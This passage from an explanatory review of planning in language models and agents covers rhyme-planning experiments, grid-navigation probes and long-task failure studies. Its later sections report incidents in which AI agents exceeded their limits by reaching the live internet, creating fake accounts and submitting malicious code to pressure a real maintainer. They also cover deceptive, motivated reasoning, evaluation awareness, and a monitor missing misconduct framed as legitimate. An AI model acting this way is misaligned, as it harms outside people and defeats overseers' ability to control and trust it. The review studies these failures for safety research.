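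Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in a second task, in which the model subtracts a number of dogs and has to write "is" or "are" before the answer. The model might have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase, but it is unlikely to have stored "is 1" that way. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so being able to calculate the answer did not ensure that they used it when choosing the verb.

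The results for couplets were more negative. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and original second lines. With the new rhyme features still active, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version, so the altered wording had not made that rhyme more likely. In a few couplets, the larger models did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

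Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training gives little incentive to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text and continues from there. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may encourage planning more.

### Where the rhyme is stored

The "rabbit" feature at the line break suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its plan there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) checked whether three families of open models do the same. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the next word, which seems to confirm the earlier finding.

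Patching gave a different result. The researchers took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. In the version of the test shown in the table, they replaced the activations of every layer at one position. Each entry shows how often, in 100 completions, the second line took the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
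|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Most of the models apparently get the rhyme from "fright" whenever they need it. Their activations at the line break also contain the rhyme, but changing that copy has almost no effect, so a study that relied on probes would have found a plan that the models don't use. Only Gemma-3-27B used the copy at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text.

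Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed this test while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model passed. Size alone therefore does not determine where a model holds its rhyme. The studies also measured different things. Ma and Rui did not test whether the words leading up to the rhyme prepare for it, so their positive result, which comes from just five pairs of lines, is evidence of forward planning only.

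Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that changing features at the last position of the prompt could redirect a rhyme in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, this raised the probability of the word "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. The paper first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. A July 2026 revision corrected the claim after further tests showed that the same change at the line break has no effect in these models. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models.

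The two papers' patching results seem to conflict. Patching never produced the intended word in Jacopin's tests, but Ma and Rui used it to redirect rhymes, even in some models with one billion parameters. At least part of the difference comes from their methods. Jacopin patched the end of the prompt and counted only one target word as a success, while Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word and accepted any word with the right sound.

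Jacopin's main claim is that these models commit to an answer early and do not correct it later. In Gemma, inserting a contradictory feature in late layers did not change the chosen rhyme, even at twice the original strength. He found a similar pattern when Llama recalled facts. Replacing the subject's activations in the first four layers changed 22.5% of the answers, but the same replacement in the last four layers changed none of 596. By those last layers, the model may already have copied the information to the end of the prompt, which would produce the same result without a special mechanism for commitment. Jacopin concedes that a lack of late correction could be a general property of such networks.

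Plans for longer texts have been harder to find. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a model's activations at the paragraph break. With a small Llama model, they recovered about as much as the paragraph's first five tokens would have revealed. Gemma 2 9B showed little sign of the next topic until the break itself. Decoding can miss a plan that exists, but these models seem to represent mainly the paragraph they are writing.

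### A language model's map of a grid

The rhyme experiments concern words, while *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concerns actions. It studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, finds its way through a grid with walls. The model receives the whole grid as text and chooses one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

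The model's goal was less stable when the grid contained a key. It always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, but it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts when there was no door, much like the agents that had learned to collect keys for their own sake.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The best probes identified about 70–75% of the cells. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but captured the walls poorly. The reconstructed grid can be used to check whether a wrong move was sensible given the information the model had, which an observer who takes the intentional stance usually has to guess. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

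This suggests planning on an internal map, but the evidence is not strong. There are only four moves, and several may be equally good, so some matches would occur by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed grid.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the next ten moves. Their best decoder predicted the next move 42% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66% of the time from activations afterwards. The activations before reasoning were better for predicting five moves in a row, but all five predictions were correct only 7% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but guessing that the agent keeps moving in the same direction would do better, because a path to a goal often repeats a direction.

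Patching changed the model's actions only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers together, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. Unlike the Sokoban study, this one therefore does not show that the decoded map or plan guides the agent.

### Stored patterns or search

A single successful prediction of a network's future move is limited evidence that it plans, because a network that has seen millions of examples may recognize the situation and recall a suitable response. In Sokoban, three further observations count against this explanation. The network's plans improve with extra time, whereas a stored answer would be available at once. The network also revises plans that do not work, and it forms plans on boards unlike those in its training, including boards with extra boxes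 and boards where walls appear or disappear during play.

The evidence from language models is less complete. The experiments on rhymes show that words a model will write later can influence its earlier computation, but there is little sign that models compare several complete lines. Jacopin's small models did not revise their choices. The phrase "in the night" could be a stock ending that the model prepares as a whole. These studies examine the network's computation before it writes each word, so they do not cover reasoning models that write out alternatives and reject some.

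Search and stored patterns can also be parts of the same process. Each step the Sokoban network takes, such as extending a route by one square, is a fixed response learned in training. The network repeats these steps and erases failed routes, so the whole process resembles search.

### How far a transformer could look ahead

Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, a transformer cannot run its layers again before it produces the next token. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that a transformer can still look ahead much further than one step per layer.

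They consider a network of places joined by one-way connections, with a target to reach. Their starting point is depth-first search, which follows one path until it finds the target or a dead end, then goes back and tries another branch. A transformer with two layers can carry this out by writing down each place it visits. For every number of layers *k* from three upward, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer that also checks, before each move, whether any of the next places leads to the target within a total of

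1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps. This gives two steps for three layers, five for five layers, nine for six and 129 for ten.

The distance grows this quickly because each layer combines the results of earlier layers. If one layer has computed which places are within one step of each other, the next can join two such steps to cover everything within two steps, and the one after that can join two of those results to reach four. On the parcel robot's map with the corridor door locked, the detour from the mail room to the office takes eight steps, so six layers would be enough to determine that it leads there.

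The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce a depth-first search, but only for the two-layer version without extra lookahead, with the first layer fixed in advance and specially arranged examples. The lookahead only detects whether the target is within range, so it does not find the shortest route or weigh one goal against another. The network must get wider as the number of places grows. Ma and Sojoudi suspect that large trained models use approximate search guided by rules of thumb instead of an exact procedure like theirs.

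## Records of language-model agents on long tasks

Records of an agent's work, called transcripts or trajectories, list its actions, their results and often the model's written reasoning. They can show behavior that nobody designed a test for.

Records of agent runs are weaker evidence of how often a behavior occurs, and why. A company that finds four bad incidents in its files can calculate a rate only if it knows how many runs gave the agent the opportunity to cause one and whether its search found every case. A record also shows only one course of events. If an agent ignored a warning at step 300, its record cannot show whether a clearer warning would have worked. To find out, somebody has to restart the run from that point and change only the warning.

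Pass-or-fail results become less informative as tasks get longer, according to *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026). A failure after hundreds of steps could have started at any of them. The survey also points out that the fault may lie in the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and stores its notes. It uses "horizon" to mean the number of steps a task requires, not how far ahead the agent looks.

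### Labelled failures on long tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The agents worked with websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot. All the runs came from benchmarks rather than everyday use.

The study measures a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent that repeats a failed click 50 times does not make the task longer. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding required steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several tasks together.

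Success rates fell in all four fields, usually with a sharp drop beyond a certain length. For website tasks, the sharp drop came after very few additions, while operating-system and database tasks could be extended further before it occurred. Some of this decline would happen even if no part became harder, because a joined task fails if any of its parts fails. A falling success rate alone is therefore not evidence that agents plan worse on long tasks.

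To find the causes, the researchers sorted the failures into seven kinds:

| Fault | Example | Mainly on long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Acts as though a page has loaded when it has not | No |
| Instruction | Puts a block in a matching bowl when told to use a mismatching one | No |
| Planning | Deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete | No |
| Accumulated errors | Treats a failed command as successful and builds on it | Yes |
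| False assumption | Assumes that every database table records a creation date | No |
| Forgotten constraint | Deletes a system file despite an early instruction to leave such files alone | Yes |
| Memory limit | Loses early observations when the history grows too long | Yes |

The first four kinds of failure arise while the agent carries out the task, and they made up 72.5% of all failures. The study attributes the other three kinds, which made up 27.5%, to the agent's design. Planning errors are only one of the first four kinds, so they account for at most 72.5% of failures. Memory faults (forgotten constraints and memory limits) account for at most 27.5%.

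Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory faults dominate as tasks get longer. They argue that the number of possible sub-plans grows rapidly with task length, and that an early planning mistake affects everything after it. Their conclusion is plausible, but the percentages combine tasks of different lengths and so do not test it. The paper also describes the 3,100 runs as all its runs in one place and as failed runs in another, so the number of failures is unclear.

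A language model assigned the labels. To check the method, two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, and the model's agreement with one expert had a kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, these values correspond to 69% and 87%. The model matched one person better than two people matched each other, so it may have reproduced that person's reading of ambiguous cases.

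The deleted backup is a clear failure of lookahead, because an agent that predicted the result of a failed transfer would have kept the backup. Other cases are harder to classify, because an agent may plan competently but leave out a constraint it has forgotten. The study therefore allows one run to have several faults. Restarting the run with the constraint repeated would help to distinguish forgetting from poor planning. If the agent then planned correctly, the original problem was probably memory.

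The researchers also matched their categories to incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents running on a system called OpenClaw. In one incident, someone got two agents to relay messages to each other, and the agents continued indefinitely because neither had a plan for stopping. These examples show that similar faults occur outside the benchmarks, but one example of each fault is not enough to tell how common it is.

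### Anthropic's search of its own records

Some failures affect people outside the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

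Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some runs with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts does not give a useful rate, because the first scan selected only about 2% of the transcripts for further examination. A flagged web address does not mean that the agent could have attacked anything, so the number of real opportunities could be far smaller than even the number of transcripts selected.

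The result also depends on whether the reviewer recognizes misconduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of Anthropic's regular monitors would probably have missed one incident because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate.

Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, though they sometimes tried to stop, and they did not coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

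The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the models' behavior more to the false description of their environment than to any decision to break out. But in one of Anthropic's own experiments, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

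### The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026 while testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems.

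AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that 17 were by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate applies only to an unusually permissive test, but it shows that the same model can behave differently from one run to the next.

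In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's earlier statement that Claude had not hidden evidence did not cover this incident.

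### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, to test whether it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. A transcript alone could not show this.

When the history of a long run gets too long for the model to process, the harness normally replaces it with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the attack was within the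 scope of the task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, the model still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack had a much larger effect, although it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

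Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models with a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

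### Predicting harm and choosing against it

A planner can predict harm correctly and still choose the harmful action, because the prediction matters only if the goal gives it enough weight. Suppose an attack would raise an agent's chance of completing its task by 25 percentage points. The agent attacks if

0.25 > *w* · *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the attack would hurt a real person and *w* is the weight the agent gives to that harm. If *w* is 1, evidence that raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.95 stops the attack. If *w* is 0.1, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.1, so no evidence about the target will stop it. An explicit ban might still work if the agent also gives weight to obeying instructions. Asking the agent whether somebody would be hurt reveals something about *q* but nothing about *w*.

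Another possibility is that the agent doesn't consider the harm while it is working. In the replays, the models' written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Asking the agent directly may therefore prompt a prediction it would not otherwise have made. Similarly, Qian and colleagues' agents had an exact simulator but seldom used it well.

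These explanations call for different remedies. Requiring the agent to assess harm before each action would help if it had failed to consider the harm, but not if it had given the harm too little weight. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the details of its training needed to test this.

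### Did newer models improve?

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not go ahead, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
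|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
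| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to about a third of runs with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same priorities might have attacked.

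The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later models did so much more often. They may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

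In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but it might have acted differently if it had believed the people were real.

### Rival explanations

The badly stated task certainly contributed to the July incident. The news site Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the challenges incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to tell the models to avoid manipulating people. The explicit ban had a large effect in the replays, which suggests that such an instruction would have helped. But when asked, Mythos 5 could usually work out that the attack was out of scope, so unclear instructions do not fully explain why it continued. It also attacked outsiders in most of the simulated exercises, even though those exercises specified a permitted target.

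The explanation that the models believed they were being tested fits the original records better than the replays. Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", and the instructions in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed had told the models they were in a simulation. If this belief had been the main cause, however, 16 clarifications should have reduced the attacks in the replays. A model might have noticed that the replays were themselves simulations and discounted the clarifications, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5. They add that when a model says it is in a simulation, this is weak evidence that it is in one, since models sometimes write this during real use.

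Simple mistakes would also explain some of the model's reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such files. The model also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the exercise's designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

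The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been random, some should have favoured leaving the maintainer alone. Mythos 5 also became more likely to reach this conclusion as the task went on, although the evidence had not changed in that direction. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks.

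This evidence has a weakness. The maintainer was a real person, so reviewers may have noticed bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated more easily than bad arguments that the maintainer was real. A fairer test would include cases in which the person is simulated, or in which believing the person is simulated would not help the agent complete its task.

If the explanation is right, these agents differ from the planners described earlier because their goals distort their beliefs. The parcel robot's goal determines which route it chooses but does not change what its map shows. An agent with distorted beliefs is harder to predict, because an observer who knows the facts and the goal must also guess which facts the agent will explain away. Reading its reasoning also gives less warning, because the agent describes a harmful action as harmless.

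The remaining explanation is that the agent was planning around obstacles. Creating accounts and pressuring a maintainer were useful only for what they might make possible later. Mythos 5 tried these steps after finding no ordinary solution, much as the parcel robot takes the detour when the corridor door is locked. Mythos 5's reasons for holding back in the simulated exercises were also mostly about whether the plan would work.

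An agent that chooses one step at a time and reads its earlier notes can also produce a connected series of actions, so the records do not prove that Mythos 5 compared whole plans. Restarting the run with an ordinary solution available would help test this. If the agent attacked to get around an obstacle, it should abandon the attack and use the ordinary solution. If it kept attacking, a learned habit or a commitment to its earlier plan would explain the behavior better than lookahead.
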